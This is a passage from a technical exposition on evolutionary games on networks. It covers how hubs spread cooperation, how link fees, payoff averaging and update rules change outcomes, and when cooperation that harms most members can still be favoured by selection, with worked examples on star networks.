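With ff-goods, when everyone cooperates at the threshold, the average scientist earns a net 1.57 times the cost of a gift, but one scientist in five has a net loss. Those who lose have a neighbour sum below 1/2.57, or 0.39, such as a scientist who receives a third of a gift because their only coauthor has two other coauthors. The worst-placed scientist receives 1/34 of a gift and loses about 92 percent of what it cost to give. As the benefit rises, the number of losers falls steadily, but the worst-placed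 scientist breaks even only at the no-harm ratio of 34, about thirteen times the critical ratio.

Half of the total payoff also goes to a smaller group of scientists with ff- and pf-goods than with pp-goods. The goods that are easiest to establish therefore concentrate payoff the most. McAvoy and colleagues find that in repeated interactions, if the scientists play tit-for-tat and expect enough further rounds, selection can favour ff-goods on this network even when b is smaller than c, in which case the average scientist loses too.

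Their other real network is the friendships in a university karate club, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded before a dispute split the club in two. McAvoy and colleagues compared the whole club with each of the two factions, this time under pairwise comparison. Only ff-goods could spread on all three networks. Pf-goods had a lower critical ratio than ff-goods on the whole club, but ff-goods had the lower ratio in one faction.

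The split also lowered the no-harm ratio. A hub that loses its links to the other faction divides its gift among fewer neighbours, so each remaining neighbour receives more. But members who lose a donor can be worse off, and the karate club is only one very small network, so splitting other networks would not necessarily reduce harm.

### Wealth in evolving populations

The payoffs so far are for populations in which everybody cooperates. In simulations, players produce the mix of strategies by imitating one another, and wealth accumulates as they do so.

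In *A Unified Framework for the Pareto Law and Matthew Effect*, Hu, Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 members on a preferential-attachment network for 100,000 steps. The members played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. After each step, members compared their latest payoff with that of a random neighbour and copied the neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Each member's total wealth was the sum of its payoffs since the start.

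Wealth was proportional to degree in both games and followed a power law, the pattern Vilfredo Pareto described for incomes in the 1890s. In one run of the Prisoner's Dilemma 21 percent of the members cooperated, and in one run of the snowdrift game 99.99 percent did, but the exponents of the two wealth distributions were almost the same, 2.90 and 2.84 in the notation used for γ. By the formula above, the richest 1 percent would hold about 11 and 12 percent of the wealth, respectively.

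In the Prisoner's Dilemma, total wealth reached about 4 billion when the temptation to defect was smallest and nearly everyone cooperated, compared with about 5.5 million when the temptation was stronger. Widespread cooperation made the population more than 700 times richer but left relative inequality largely unchanged. The absolute gap between hubs and peripheral nodes grew with total wealth.

No member can end up with a negative payoff in Hu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0, the same as when both defect. The result therefore supports the link between degree and wealth but is not evidence about whether cooperation harms anyone. *Interplay between evolutionary game and network structure* also reports power-law distributions of accumulated payoff, on networks where newcomers prefer to link to members with high payoffs.

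Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco examined public goods games on networks in 2008. *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), a press release from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, reports that they computed the distribution of wealth and found that it depends strongly on the diversity of members' positions. According to *How a simple mathematic formula is starting to explain the bizarre prevalence* (2008), cooperation spread more easily and wealth was distributed much more fairly when cooperators divided a fixed total among their pools than when they contributed a fixed amount to each. In a later summary, Santos, Santos and colleagues (2009) add that cooperation gained most when both wealth and social ties followed a power law.

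The finding about fairness is surprising because the order is reversed when everyone on the five-member star cooperates. With contributions doubled, the hub earns 5 of the 13 units gained (38 percent) if each member puts 1 unit into every pool, but 2.68 of 5 units (54 percent) if each member divides a single unit among its pools. The most likely explanation is that the two conventions left the simulated populations with different numbers of cooperators. If so, fairness depends on the mix of strategies as well as on how cooperators contribute.

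### Equal to what?

In other simulations, more cooperation went with less inequality. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Combined effect of incentives and coupling in multigames in two-layer networks*, simulated 4,096 members playing a Prisoner's Dilemma on a scale-free network and another 4,096 playing a public goods game on a regular network. Some members could see payoffs on the other network and copy the most successful strategy there. Defectors paid a tax of less than 30 percent, which went to cooperators with below-average payoffs. On both networks, the Gini coefficient fell as the share of cooperators rose.

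The result is consistent with the harm that McAvoy and colleagues found, because the two studies use different baselines. McAvoy and colleagues compare universal cooperation with universal defection, where everyone has a payoff of 0. Jiang and colleagues leave out universal defection, since the Gini coefficient is meaningless there, and compare populations with more and fewer cooperators. A population that mixes cooperators and defectors can be very unequal, because defectors collect benefits without contributing.

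The five-member star with pp-goods, b = 2 and c = 1 illustrates the difference:

| State | Hub | Each peripheral node | Normalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hub defects | 8 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Everyone cooperates | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |

Payoffs are more unequal under universal cooperation than under universal defection, but less unequal than in a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Whether cooperation appears to increase or reduce inequality therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with.

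On a regular network, everyone gets the same payoff when all cooperate, so inequality disappears with the last defectors. The Gini coefficient was generally higher on the scale-free network of Jiang and colleagues. When the two networks were separate, everyone on the scale-free one cooperated, and average payoff rose almost linearly with degree. The tax also complicates the comparison because it moves payoff from defectors to poor cooperators, which reduces inequality even if nobody changes strategy.

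Abián and colleagues find the same association on networks whose members form and cut links. Each member aims for between 1 and 10 partners, which rules out large hubs. Each link deducts 2 units per turn from both members' payoffs, so mutual cooperation earns each of them 1, mutual defection loses each of them 1, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 2. In populations of 100 where personality and past experience had equal weight, the normalised Gini after 300 turns was 0.135 if members were unusually agreeable and 0.183 if they were typical. Almost nobody in these populations had a negative payoff, but everyone did when members were unusually disagreeable. The starting point matters here too, because widespread defection in this model pushes payoffs below 0 instead of leaving everyone at 0.

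More cooperators can also mean more inequality. Kejriwal and Luo (2025), in *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions*, simulated exchanges on three real networks: 4,039 Facebook users, 5,242 physicists and 5,881 Bitcoin traders. Every member began with 100 units and kept one strategy throughout. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, every member played once with a random neighbour. Two cooperators received 1 unit each from a central bank, two defectors paid it 2 each, and a defector took 3 from a cooperator. A quarter of the members chose at random and another quarter played tit-for-tat, and Kejriwal and Luo varied the rest. With an unlimited bank, the final Gini coefficients were:

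| Cooperators / defectors | Facebook | Physicists | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% / 37.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 25% / 25% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 37.5% / 12.5% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Kejriwal and Luo attribute the jump in the last row to the bank, which can reward pairs of cooperators indefinitely. Degree probably also contributes, because hubs take part in more exchanges and so collect more rewards. When members' strategies depended on their degree and the bank was unlimited, Gini coefficients ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 if the best-connected third mostly cooperated, and from 0.04 to 0.54 if it mostly defected. When the bank had limited funds, replacing defectors with cooperators had a less regular effect. It raised inequality on all three networks if the bank started empty, but slightly lowered it on the Facebook network if the bank started with 10,000 units.

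Members in this model start with 100 units, cannot lose more than they have, and stop playing when they have nothing left. The ordinary Gini coefficient works as intended only because these rules keep balances from falling below zero. In most runs, inequality peaked after about 100 rounds and then declined, so stopping the simulation at that point would have suggested that inequality always rises.

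## How rich hubs spread cooperation, and what link costs do to them

Kejriwal and Luo gave each member one strategy for the whole simulation, so a hub's wealth had no effect on how its neighbours behaved. When members imitate each other, the neighbours of a hub with many donors copy its strategy because it earns more than they do. If the hub cooperates, its wealth therefore helps spread cooperation as well as resulting from it.

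### A cooperating hub and a defecting hub

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco made this effect well known in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005). They simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma on networks grown by preferential attachment, with cooperators on half of the nodes at the start. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, which lies between 1 and 2, and every other outcome pays 0. Payoffs add up over links. To update, a member x picks a random neighbour y and, if y earned more, copies y's strategy with probability

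(P_y − P_x) / (T·k_max),

where P is payoff and k_max is the larger of the two members' degrees. Cooperation became the dominant behaviour over the whole range of T, and did so in the snowdrift game too.

To see why, let T = 1.5 and compare two hubs with 50 neighbours each, one cooperating and one defecting. At the start, half of each hub's neighbours cooperate.

| Stage | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
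|---|---|---|
| Half of the neighbours cooperate | 25 | 37.5 |
| Five neighbours have switched to the hub's strategy | 30 | 30 |
| All neighbours have the hub's strategy | 50 | 0 |

The defecting hub starts out richer, and a cooperating neighbour with a payoff of 1 copies it with probability 36.5/75, or 49 percent, each time it compares itself with the hub. But each neighbour who switches to defection stops donating, which lowers the defecting hub's payoff by 1.5, while each neighbour of the cooperating hub who switches to cooperation raises that hub's payoff by 1. After five neighbours have switched on each side, the two hubs have equal payoffs, and any further switches put the cooperating hub ahead.

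The cooperating hub is then hard to displace, because members never copy a neighbour who earns less than they do, and a peripheral node with two neighbours can earn at most 3. The defecting hub loses this protection once its donors are gone, because any neighbour with a positive payoff can convert it. Each time the hub picks a peripheral cooperator who earns 1 for comparison, that cooperator has only a 1.3 percent chance of converting the hub, since the rule divides by the hub's large degree, while a neighbouring hub that earns 49 from cooperators has a 65 percent chance.

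Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, show one such conversion in a simulation with T = 1.5. The last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 rounds. After a cooperating hub converted it, the defectors around it soon began cooperating too, and the share of cooperators rose quickly.

Links between hubs help cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compared scale-free networks whose nodes had the same degrees but were linked differently. Cooperators did better on networks grown by preferential attachment, where the oldest and best-connected nodes tend to be neighbours, than on randomly linked networks.

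All three studies measured how common cooperation became, not how payoffs were distributed. When everyone cooperates, payoffs are proportional to degree, as with pp-goods. But nobody can have a negative payoff in the game that Santos and Pacheco used or in Hu and colleagues' version, so these games provide no evidence about harm.

### When defecting neighbours cost the hub something

That game is also lenient towards hubs, because a cooperator loses nothing to a defector. In the donation game it loses c, and a hub can have many defecting neighbours. If a share x of its k neighbours cooperate, a cooperating hub earns

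k(bx − c),

which is positive only if x exceeds c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, a hub with 50 neighbours earns 10 if 60 percent of them cooperate and −10 if 40 percent do. A large number of links makes a well-supported hub rich and an exploited hub very poor, and nobody copies a poor hub.

Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, tested how much this matters by starting with 5,000 defectors and letting cooperators appear only through rare random changes of strategy. Cooperation could spread in the lenient game. In the donation game, with c set to b − 1, cooperation was much lower and survived only near the lowest benefit they tried, b = 1.1. At that value a gift is worth 11 times its cost, and a cooperating hub has a positive payoff as soon as more than 9 percent of its neighbours cooperate. At b = 1.5 it needs more than a third of them, which is difficult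 when almost everyone defects.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts had already found that the loss a cooperator suffers from a defector deters cooperation more than the temptation to defect does. In their simulations, scale-free networks largely neutralised the temptation but not the loss.

Even in the lenient game, a rare cooperator has to get established. Ichinose and Sayama found less cooperation as they raised the average degree from 4 to 16, probably because a new cooperator has more defecting neighbours when the degree is higher. When T was above about 1.8 and the average degree was 8, cooperators often failed to take over the hubs.

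The feedback amplifies whichever strategy takes hold in the hubs. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, describe the result as a coordination problem for the whole population, even though each pair of neighbours still plays a Prisoner's Dilemma. On homogeneous networks, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist instead. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found that the more unequal the degrees, the more the outcome depends on how a few influential members behave at the start. Populations coped best with a growing number of social dilemmas when degrees were moderately unequal. These results also concern how strategies spread, not how payoffs are distributed.

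### A fee for every link

So far, members have paid no fee for having a neighbour. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, charges every member a fee h for each link, whether the member cooperates or defects. The fee stands for the effort of building and maintaining a contact.

With pp-goods and universal cooperation, a node with k links now earns k(b − c − h). Let b − c = 1, and compare a hub that has 50 links with a peripheral node that has one:

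| Fee h | Hub, everyone cooperates | Peripheral node, everyone cooperates | Hub, everyone defects | Peripheral node, everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 | −25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −1 |
| 1.2 | −10 | −0.2 | −60 | −1.2 |

At h = 1.2, everyone has a negative payoff, and the hub loses by far the most. If players copy only richer neighbours, the hub now copies the peripheral node rather than the other way round, even though both may have the same proportion of good and bad partners. In Masuda's words, well-connected players succeed "not owing to playing well but owing to the connectivity", and at this fee their extra links put them at a disadvantage.

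Masuda simulated 5,000 members with an average of 8 neighbours, mainly in the same lenient game and with the same copying rule as Santos and Pacheco. For comparison, Masuda also used random networks on which everyone had exactly 8 neighbours. The fee did not affect cooperation there, because it took the same amount from everyone. On scale-free networks it had a large effect:

| Fee h | Who earns more | Main direction of copying | Cooperation on scale-free networks |
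|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs | From hubs to peripheral nodes | Higher than on regular networks |
| 0.24 to about 2 | Peripheral nodes | From peripheral nodes to hubs | Advantage shrinks and is gone at h = 1 |
| Above about 2 | Peripheral nodes | From peripheral nodes to hubs, slowly | Still about half after 5,000 generations, as at the start |

At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than regular ones only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1. Masuda expects the high level of cooperation in the last row to fall eventually. It lasts a long time because peripheral nodes with few neighbours rarely change strategy when the fee is high, and some kept their initial strategy for more than 300,000 generations.

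The first break occurs at a fee of 0.24, well below the fee of 1 at which links stop being profitable in a fully cooperative population. Links are less profitable while many members defect. If a fifth of the members cooperate, T is 1.5 and strategies are spread at random, a link yields an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.28 before the fee. A fee of 0.3 would then make each additional link a loss on average. A small fee can therefore remove the hubs' influence before cooperation has spread enough to make their links profitable.

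Masuda reports that with T = 1.5, average payoff rose linearly with degree when the fee was below 0.24 and fell with degree when it was higher. The same three ranges appeared in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma where exploited cooperators lose c. In the snowdrift game, the fee also removed the advantage of scale-free networks, though it reduced cooperation less.

### Who is worse off when links cost money

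The fee makes a negative payoff harder to interpret, because members also lose money when everyone defects. In the row for h = 1.2 above, the hub loses 10 if everyone cooperates and 60 if everyone defects, while the peripheral node loses 0.2 and 1.2 respectively. Cooperation still improves the hub's payoff by 50 and the peripheral node's by 1, as it does when links are free.

A fee that everyone pays regardless of strategy cancels out of this comparison for every kind of good. It changes who is rich and whose strategy spreads, but not whom cooperation harms. Comparing payoffs with zero still matters if members can give up their links and stop paying. At h = 1.2, all of them would then do better alone, and the hub would gain the most by leaving. Masuda keeps the networks fixed and suggests that environmental problems and political conflicts can resemble them, because people often cannot avoid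 taking part.

The fee h needed to make hubs poorer than peripheral nodes also depends on the type of good. When everyone cooperates, each additional link adds b − c − h to a member's payoff with pp-goods and b − h with pf-goods. With ff-goods, it adds b/⟨k⟩ − h on average if neighbours' degrees are unrelated. With b = 2, c = 1 and an average degree of 4, the hubs' advantage disappears at a fee of 1 for pp-goods, 2 for pf-goods and 0.5 for ff-goods.

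The star is an exception, because the hub's neighbours have nobody else to give to. With ff-goods on the five-member star and a fee of h = 1.2 per link, the hub earns 7 − 4.8 = 2.2 and each peripheral node earns −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7. The hub would become the poorest member only if the fee exceeded 2.5. Until then, the hub's strategy is still the one that spreads, and the peripheral nodes are still half a unit worse off than under universal defection.

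### Payoffs averaged over links

Averaging payoffs over links, as Allen and colleagues do, also removes the hub's advantage with pp-goods, and with it most of the boost to cooperation. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) compares summed and averaged payoffs on scale-free and random networks, and finds that summing promotes cooperation far more over a large range of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper also introduces a third method of combining payoffs, which gives results somewhat like those for summing but with less cooperation.

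Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from one method to the other. They gave each member the score

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is its summed payoff, k its degree and α a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the score is the sum, and cooperation dominated for all values of T between 1 and 2. At α = 0 it is the average, and cooperators practically died out once T exceeded 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

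However, strategies spread from well-connected to poorly connected members at every value of α above 0, and the direction reversed only at 0. This is probably because hubs score much higher than other members even when α is small. When all cooperate and each link yields a payoff of 1, a member with k links scores 1 + α(k − 1). At α = 0.1, a member with 50 links therefore scores 5.9 and a member with two scores 1.1. Cooperators still occupied most hubs when α was close to 0, but they lost them to defectors more often and so had less time to convert their neighbours.

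Ichinose and Sayama also found that poorly connected members do most of the spreading when payoffs are averaged. In their simulations, as the average degree increased, cooperation fell when payoffs were summed and rose when they were averaged, which narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Averaging payoffs over links and charging a fee per link are different corrections. If a member with k links and a total payoff of P is charged Masuda's fee of h per link, its average payoff is (P − hk)/k, or P/k − h. The fee lowers every member's average by h, so the differences between neighbours' averages don't change, even though the total fee for a hub with 50 links is 50 times that for a peripheral node with one.

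Whether averaging also removes inequality depends on what the payoff represents. These models use one number for both how well off a member is and how likely others are to copy that member. An average can be a reasonable measure of influence, since people judging a way of dealing with partners may well look at how it performs per partner. But it is a poor measure of welfare if payoffs are money or food. A trader who makes 1 unit on each of 50 deals has 50 units to spend, even though the average is 1.

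Averaging divides each member's total payoff by its number of links. The result can measure welfare if each member has a fixed amount of time and spreads it evenly over its links, so that a hub with 50 neighbours gets only a fiftieth of the usual benefit from each. But then the hub should also give each neighbour only a fiftieth of the usual benefit, and a peripheral node whose only neighbour is the hub would receive no more than that. Averaging instead leaves that node with the full benefit. Maciejewski and colleagues argued for sums because of this inconsistency.

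A model can separate the two purposes by using average payoffs to determine who copies whom and total payoffs to measure how well off each member is. In a fully cooperative population with pp-goods, the hub then has no special influence but is still 50 times as wealthy as a member with one link. Equal averages therefore don't show that cooperation makes members equally well off.

### How often hubs revise their strategy

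A hub can protect cooperation by changing its strategy rarely, even if it has no greater influence in each comparison. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) let each member revise its strategy at its own rate. They used the donation game with averaged payoffs, weak selection and death-birth updating.

Among networks of about 100 members with an average degree of 6, the scale-free network required the highest benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation when all members revised their strategies equally often. The order reversed when each member's revision rate was 1 divided by its degree, so that a hub with 20 neighbours revised a tenth as often as a member with two. The scale-free network then required the lowest ratio, which was below the average degree. When hubs revised more often than other members, cooperation was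 even harder to establish than when everyone revised equally often.

A simplified calculation in the paper shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a cooperator has on average Q more cooperating neighbours than a defector who competes with it to be copied. Its advantage in average payoff is

bQ/⟨k⟩ − c,

so cooperation has the edge if b/c exceeds ⟨k⟩/Q. With equal revision rates, Q is about 1 and the ratio has to exceed the average degree. A hub that rarely revises stays cooperative long enough for its neighbours to copy it and form a cluster, which raises Q above 1. If Q were 1.2 and the average degree 6, a ratio of 5 would be enough. A hub that revises often has many chances to pick up defection from one of its neighbours before such a cluster exists.

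This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about scale-free networks. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a response to Santos and Pacheco, had already found that the result depends strongly on the rule for updating strategies. Under Santos and Pacheco's rule, successful hubs almost never change strategy, because a poorer neighbour cannot convert them. Meng and colleagues measured the average share of cooperators in simulations, as Santos and Pacheco had, but used death-birth updating with equal rates. They found that heterogeneous networks then reduced cooperation. The update rule seems to account for much of the disagreement.

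The study found that, over long periods in which strategies occasionally changed at random, members of a scale-free network earned more when hubs rarely revised their strategies than when everyone revised equally often. Hubs that revise rarely can therefore raise payoffs in general by keeping cooperation going for longer. But the reported payoffs are averages over links, so they don't show how total wealth is divided.

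### Links that come and go

Real contacts are rarely all active at once. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) divided time into periods of a set number of rounds and randomly chose a fraction of a network's links to activate in each period. Members played the donation game with their active neighbours, added up the payoffs and changed strategies by imitation updating.

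One study compared scale-free networks of 200 members with regular networks of the same average degree, 6, under weak selection. When all links were permanent, the scale-free networks needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) than the regular ones for selection to favour cooperation starting from a single cooperator. When only 30 percent of links were active in each period, the scale-free networks needed a lower ratio than the regular ones. When 70 percent were active and each period was long, regular networks were again better for cooperation.

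Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how fast strategies spread. On any one set of active links, a cooperator is less likely to take over a scale-free network than a regular one, but strategies spread faster through the hubs. This speed lets cooperators form clusters before the links change, which gives them a better start in the next period. When links are sparse, the faster spread outweighs the lower chance of takeover. When links are dense, scale-free networks have a smaller advantage in speed and a larger disadvantage in the chance of takeover. Speed also matters less when periods are longer, because strategies have time to spread on slower networks too.

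The pattern also appeared in simulations of the game and imitation that used records of real face-to-face contact at a conference, on a hospital ward, in a high school and in an office. Li and colleagues grouped the contacts into short or long time windows, and compared each resulting network with one that had the same number of links spread almost evenly among members. With windows of 30 minutes or two hours, the real, unequal networks were better for cooperation. With windows of six or twelve hours, which each contained many more contacts, the equalised networks were better.

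Li and colleagues measured how likely cooperation was to take over and how long it took, but not members' payoffs, which can be calculated for pp-goods. If a random 30 percent of links are active, a hub with 50 potential neighbours has 15 active ones on average, and a member with four has 1.2. If everyone cooperates, their average payoffs are 15(b − c) and 1.2(b − c), a ratio of 12.5, the same as if all links were permanent. Random activation can make cooperation easier to establish on a heterogeneous network, but the hub keeps the same relative advantage over time.

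## Why cooperation that harms most members can still spread

In the lenient Prisoner's Dilemma that Santos and Pacheco used, rich hubs spread cooperation and nobody ends up with a negative payoff. With ff-goods, however, hubs can spread cooperation that leaves almost everyone else worse off than if everyone defected. McAvoy and colleagues derived the exact condition for cooperation to spread under weak selection. The condition compares neighbours' payoffs while cooperators and defectors coexist, so it doesn't depend on how members fare once everyone cooperates.

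### The selection condition

Suppose that a member chosen with probability proportional to its degree cooperates. Under pairwise comparison, selection favours cooperators over defectors if this member's expected payoff is higher than that of a randomly chosen neighbour. These expected payoffs are averages over the mixtures of strategies that the population would pass through if payoffs did not influence copying.

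A cooperator can out-earn its neighbours only if its donors cooperate more often than theirs do, so the calculation needs to know how often any two members have the same strategy. Put one token on node i and another on node j. At each step, pick one of the two tokens at random and move it to a random neighbour of the node it is on. The coalescence time τ_ij (tau) is the average number of steps until the tokens meet. The tokens trace the two members' strategies back through the neighbours they copied, and if the traces meet, both strategies have the same origin. The longer this takes, the more often i and j differ. For two different nodes,

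τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_ℓ p_iℓ τ_ℓj + ½ Σ_ℓ p_jℓ τ_iℓ,

and τ_ii = 0. This gives one linear equation for each pair of members, or 71,631 equations for the network of 379 scientists. The critical ratio is then

(b/c)* = [Σ_{i,j} π_i p_ij τ_ij g_j] / [Σ_{i,j} π_i p_ij Σ_ℓ (τ_iℓ − τ_jℓ) β_ℓj].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π_i | Probability that a strategy starting at i takes over if payoffs have no influence; here, i's degree divided by the sum of all degrees |
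| p_ij | Probability that a random neighbour of i is j: 1/k_i if they are neighbours, otherwise 0 |
| τ_ij | Coalescence time of i and j |
| g_j | What j pays when it cooperates, in units of c: k_j for pp-goods, 1 for ff- and pf-goods |
| β_ℓj | What j receives from ℓ when ℓ cooperates, in units of b: 1 for pp- and pf-goods, 1/k_ℓ for ff-goods, and 0 if they are not neighbours |

The product π_i p_ij is the same for every pair of neighbours, so both sums amount to averages over links, counting each link once in each direction. In the lower sum, j is a member who receives a gift from ℓ, and i is the neighbour j compares payoffs with. The gift helps cooperation spread if ℓ shares j's strategy more often than i's. It hinders cooperation if ℓ and i are the same member, because i is then helping its own competitor.

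### Why only the benefits decide whether cooperation can spread

Costs appear only in the upper sum, which is always positive, so they affect the size of the critical ratio but not its sign. The sign depends on the lower sum, which contains only benefits. If the lower sum is negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperators, and selection can instead favour members who incur a cost to harm their neighbours. Since pp- and pf-goods deliver the same benefits, a network that can support one can also support the other.

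On the five-member star, the coalescence time is 2.2 for the hub and a peripheral node, and 3.2 for two peripheral nodes. When the hub is the recipient and one peripheral node is its competitor, each of the other three peripheral nodes adds 3.2 − 2.2 = 1 to the lower sum. The competitor also gives to the hub, which subtracts 2.2 and leaves 0.8. When a peripheral node is the recipient, its only donor is the hub, which is also its competitor. The result is −2.2 if the hub gives it a full b, and −0.55 if the hub gives it a quarter of b.

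With pp- and pf-goods, the average of the two results is (0.8 − 2.2)/2 = −0.7, so selection can never favour cooperation. With ff-goods it is (0.8 − 0.55)/2 = 0.125, which gives a critical ratio of 2.2/0.125 = 17.6. Dividing the hub's gift leaves each peripheral node with too little to cover its own cost. It also makes it easier for cooperation to spread, because a cooperating hub gives less help to the members it competes with.

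For ff-goods on a star with N members, the formula of McAvoy and colleagues simplifies to (6N² − 14N + 8)/(N³ − 6N² + 6N), or about 6/N when N is large. The no-harm ratio is N − 1:

| Members of the star | Critical ratio | No-harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 99 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 499 |

On the five-member star, selection favours cooperation only when everyone gains from it. With six members, for some benefit values, selection favours cooperation that harms five of them. With eleven or more, selection can favour ff-goods whose cost exceeds their benefit.

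On a regular network, the lower sum is negative for all three goods, so selection under pairwise comparison never favours cooperators. Among unequal networks, more can support ff-goods than pp- or pf-goods. McAvoy and colleagues found many random networks of 100 members on which ff-goods have a positive critical ratio and pp-goods do not.

### How a cooperator takes over a star

When one peripheral node starts cooperating in ff-goods on a star of 500 defectors, it gives up c and receives nothing, so its payoff is −c. The hub receives the whole gift, so its payoff is b. Selection disfavors the cooperator at this stage, but copying is noisy, so the hub may still copy it by chance.

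The hub then cooperates too. It pays c once and receives b from every peripheral node that cooperates, while a defecting peripheral node earns only its share of the hub's gift, b/(N − 1). The hub out-earns everyone else once the number of cooperating peripheral nodes exceeds

c/b + 1/(N − 1).

With b = 2 and c = 1, one cooperating peripheral node is enough to put the hub ahead. With b = 0.1 it takes eleven, which the hub can easily gain by chance. Each update involves one randomly chosen member, so the hub updates its strategy only once in 500 updates on average, while hundreds of peripheral nodes compare themselves with it. Once the hub is ahead, selection favours every further conversion to cooperation, and each conversion adds b to the hub's income.

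Now reverse the roles, so that one peripheral node defects while the other 499 members cooperate. If the hub copies the defector, selection helps defection spread from there, because a defecting hub pays nothing and earns at least as much as any peripheral node. The difference lies in how hard it is to win over the hub:

| Hub's lead over the newcomer (N = 500, c = 1) | b = 2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
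| A lone cooperator among defectors | 3 | 1.1 |
| A lone defector among cooperators | 995 | 48.8 |

If the hub copies according to the Fermi function with noise K = 100, then at b = 2 it copies the lone cooperator in 49 percent of comparisons and the lone defector in about one in 21,000, because the lone cooperator faces a poor hub and the lone defector a very rich one. For any positive b and c, this difference becomes large enough for selection to favour cooperation if the star has enough members.

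### Copying a strategy without the position

This mechanism works only because peripheral nodes copy the hub's strategy without regard to its position. At b = 2, on a 500-node star where every other node cooperates, a defecting peripheral node earns 0.004 and the hub earns about 995. If the peripheral node copies the hub, its payoff falls to −0.996. The hub earns so much because 498 members give to it, and cooperating does not bring a peripheral node any more donors.

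A member that worked out its own best response would not make this mistake. In a one-round game, it would defect on any network, because it gets nothing back from its own gift.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated members using best response in a range of two-player games. At each step, each member had a 10 percent chance of switching to the strategy that would have earned it most against its neighbours' last choices. When half of the members cooperated at the start, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks all ended up with practically the same level of cooperation as a population in which everyone meets everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means everyone defects. The network had a notable effect only in coordination games, in which members do best by matching their neighbours, and only on lattices. The same team's review,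 *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), also concludes that best response suppresses the effect of population structure, with one relevant exception.

Members can avoid the mistake with less calculation than this. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) studies members who compare their payoff with a level they aspire to and are more likely to change strategy if they fall short of it. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) classes this rule as purely intrinsic, unlike extrinsic rules such as imitation. Suppose everyone on the five-member star with ff-goods, b = 2 and c = 1, aspires to a payoff of 0. Under universal cooperation, the hub earns 7 and is satisfied, while the peripheral nodes earn −0.5 and tend to switch. The first to defect earns 0.5 and is then satisfied too. If the peripheral nodes aspired to 1 instead, neither strategy would satisfy them, so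 the outcome depends on the aspiration level.

How serious the objection is depends on what the copying represents. In genetic evolution, the hub's offspring inherit its strategy without judging it and settle at the periphery, whether or not the strategy benefits them there. Something similar can happen in an organisation where newcomers adopt the habits of successful colleagues, which is how McAvoy and colleagues interpret death-birth updating. The objection is stronger for people who have played the game for a while, because those at the periphery can notice that they do better in rounds when they give nothing.

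Copying can also fail to spread harmful cooperation if members effectively compare themselves with others in the same position. This happens on a star under death-birth updating. A peripheral node that abandons its strategy always copies the hub, its only neighbour, regardless of how much the hub earns. When the hub abandons its strategy, the peripheral nodes compete to have theirs copied. They all receive the same from the hub, but those who cooperate have paid c, so they always earn less than those who defect, however large the benefit.

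A common pool makes a difference because contributors get part of their contribution back. In Wang and Su's *Public goods games on any population structure*, every member of a star organises a pool with its neighbours and averages its payoffs over the pools it belongs to. On large stars, selection then favours cooperation when the multiplier r exceeds 4, under death-birth updating and the other rules they tested. A cooperating peripheral node contributes c to each of two pools. It gets back rc/2 from its own pool, which it shares only with the hub, and almost nothing from the hub's large pool. This return exceeds the 2c it contributes when r is greater than 4, so a self-interested peripheral node would contribute above the same threshold without copying anyone.

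### Rich clubs under different update rules

Nodes at the edge of a rich club have several central neighbours instead of one. As the number of peripheral nodes n grows while the number of central nodes m stays fixed, the critical ratio under pairwise comparison tends to 4m − 1 for pp-goods and to 0 for ff- and pf-goods. For large n, the ratio for pf-goods is approximately (8m − 2)/n, and the ratio for ff-goods is m times as high. With six central nodes, the exact formulas of McAvoy and colleagues give:

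| Peripheral nodes | pp, pairwise comparison | pf, pairwise comparison | ff, pairwise comparison | ff, death-birth | No-harm ratio for ff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 91 | 17.5 |
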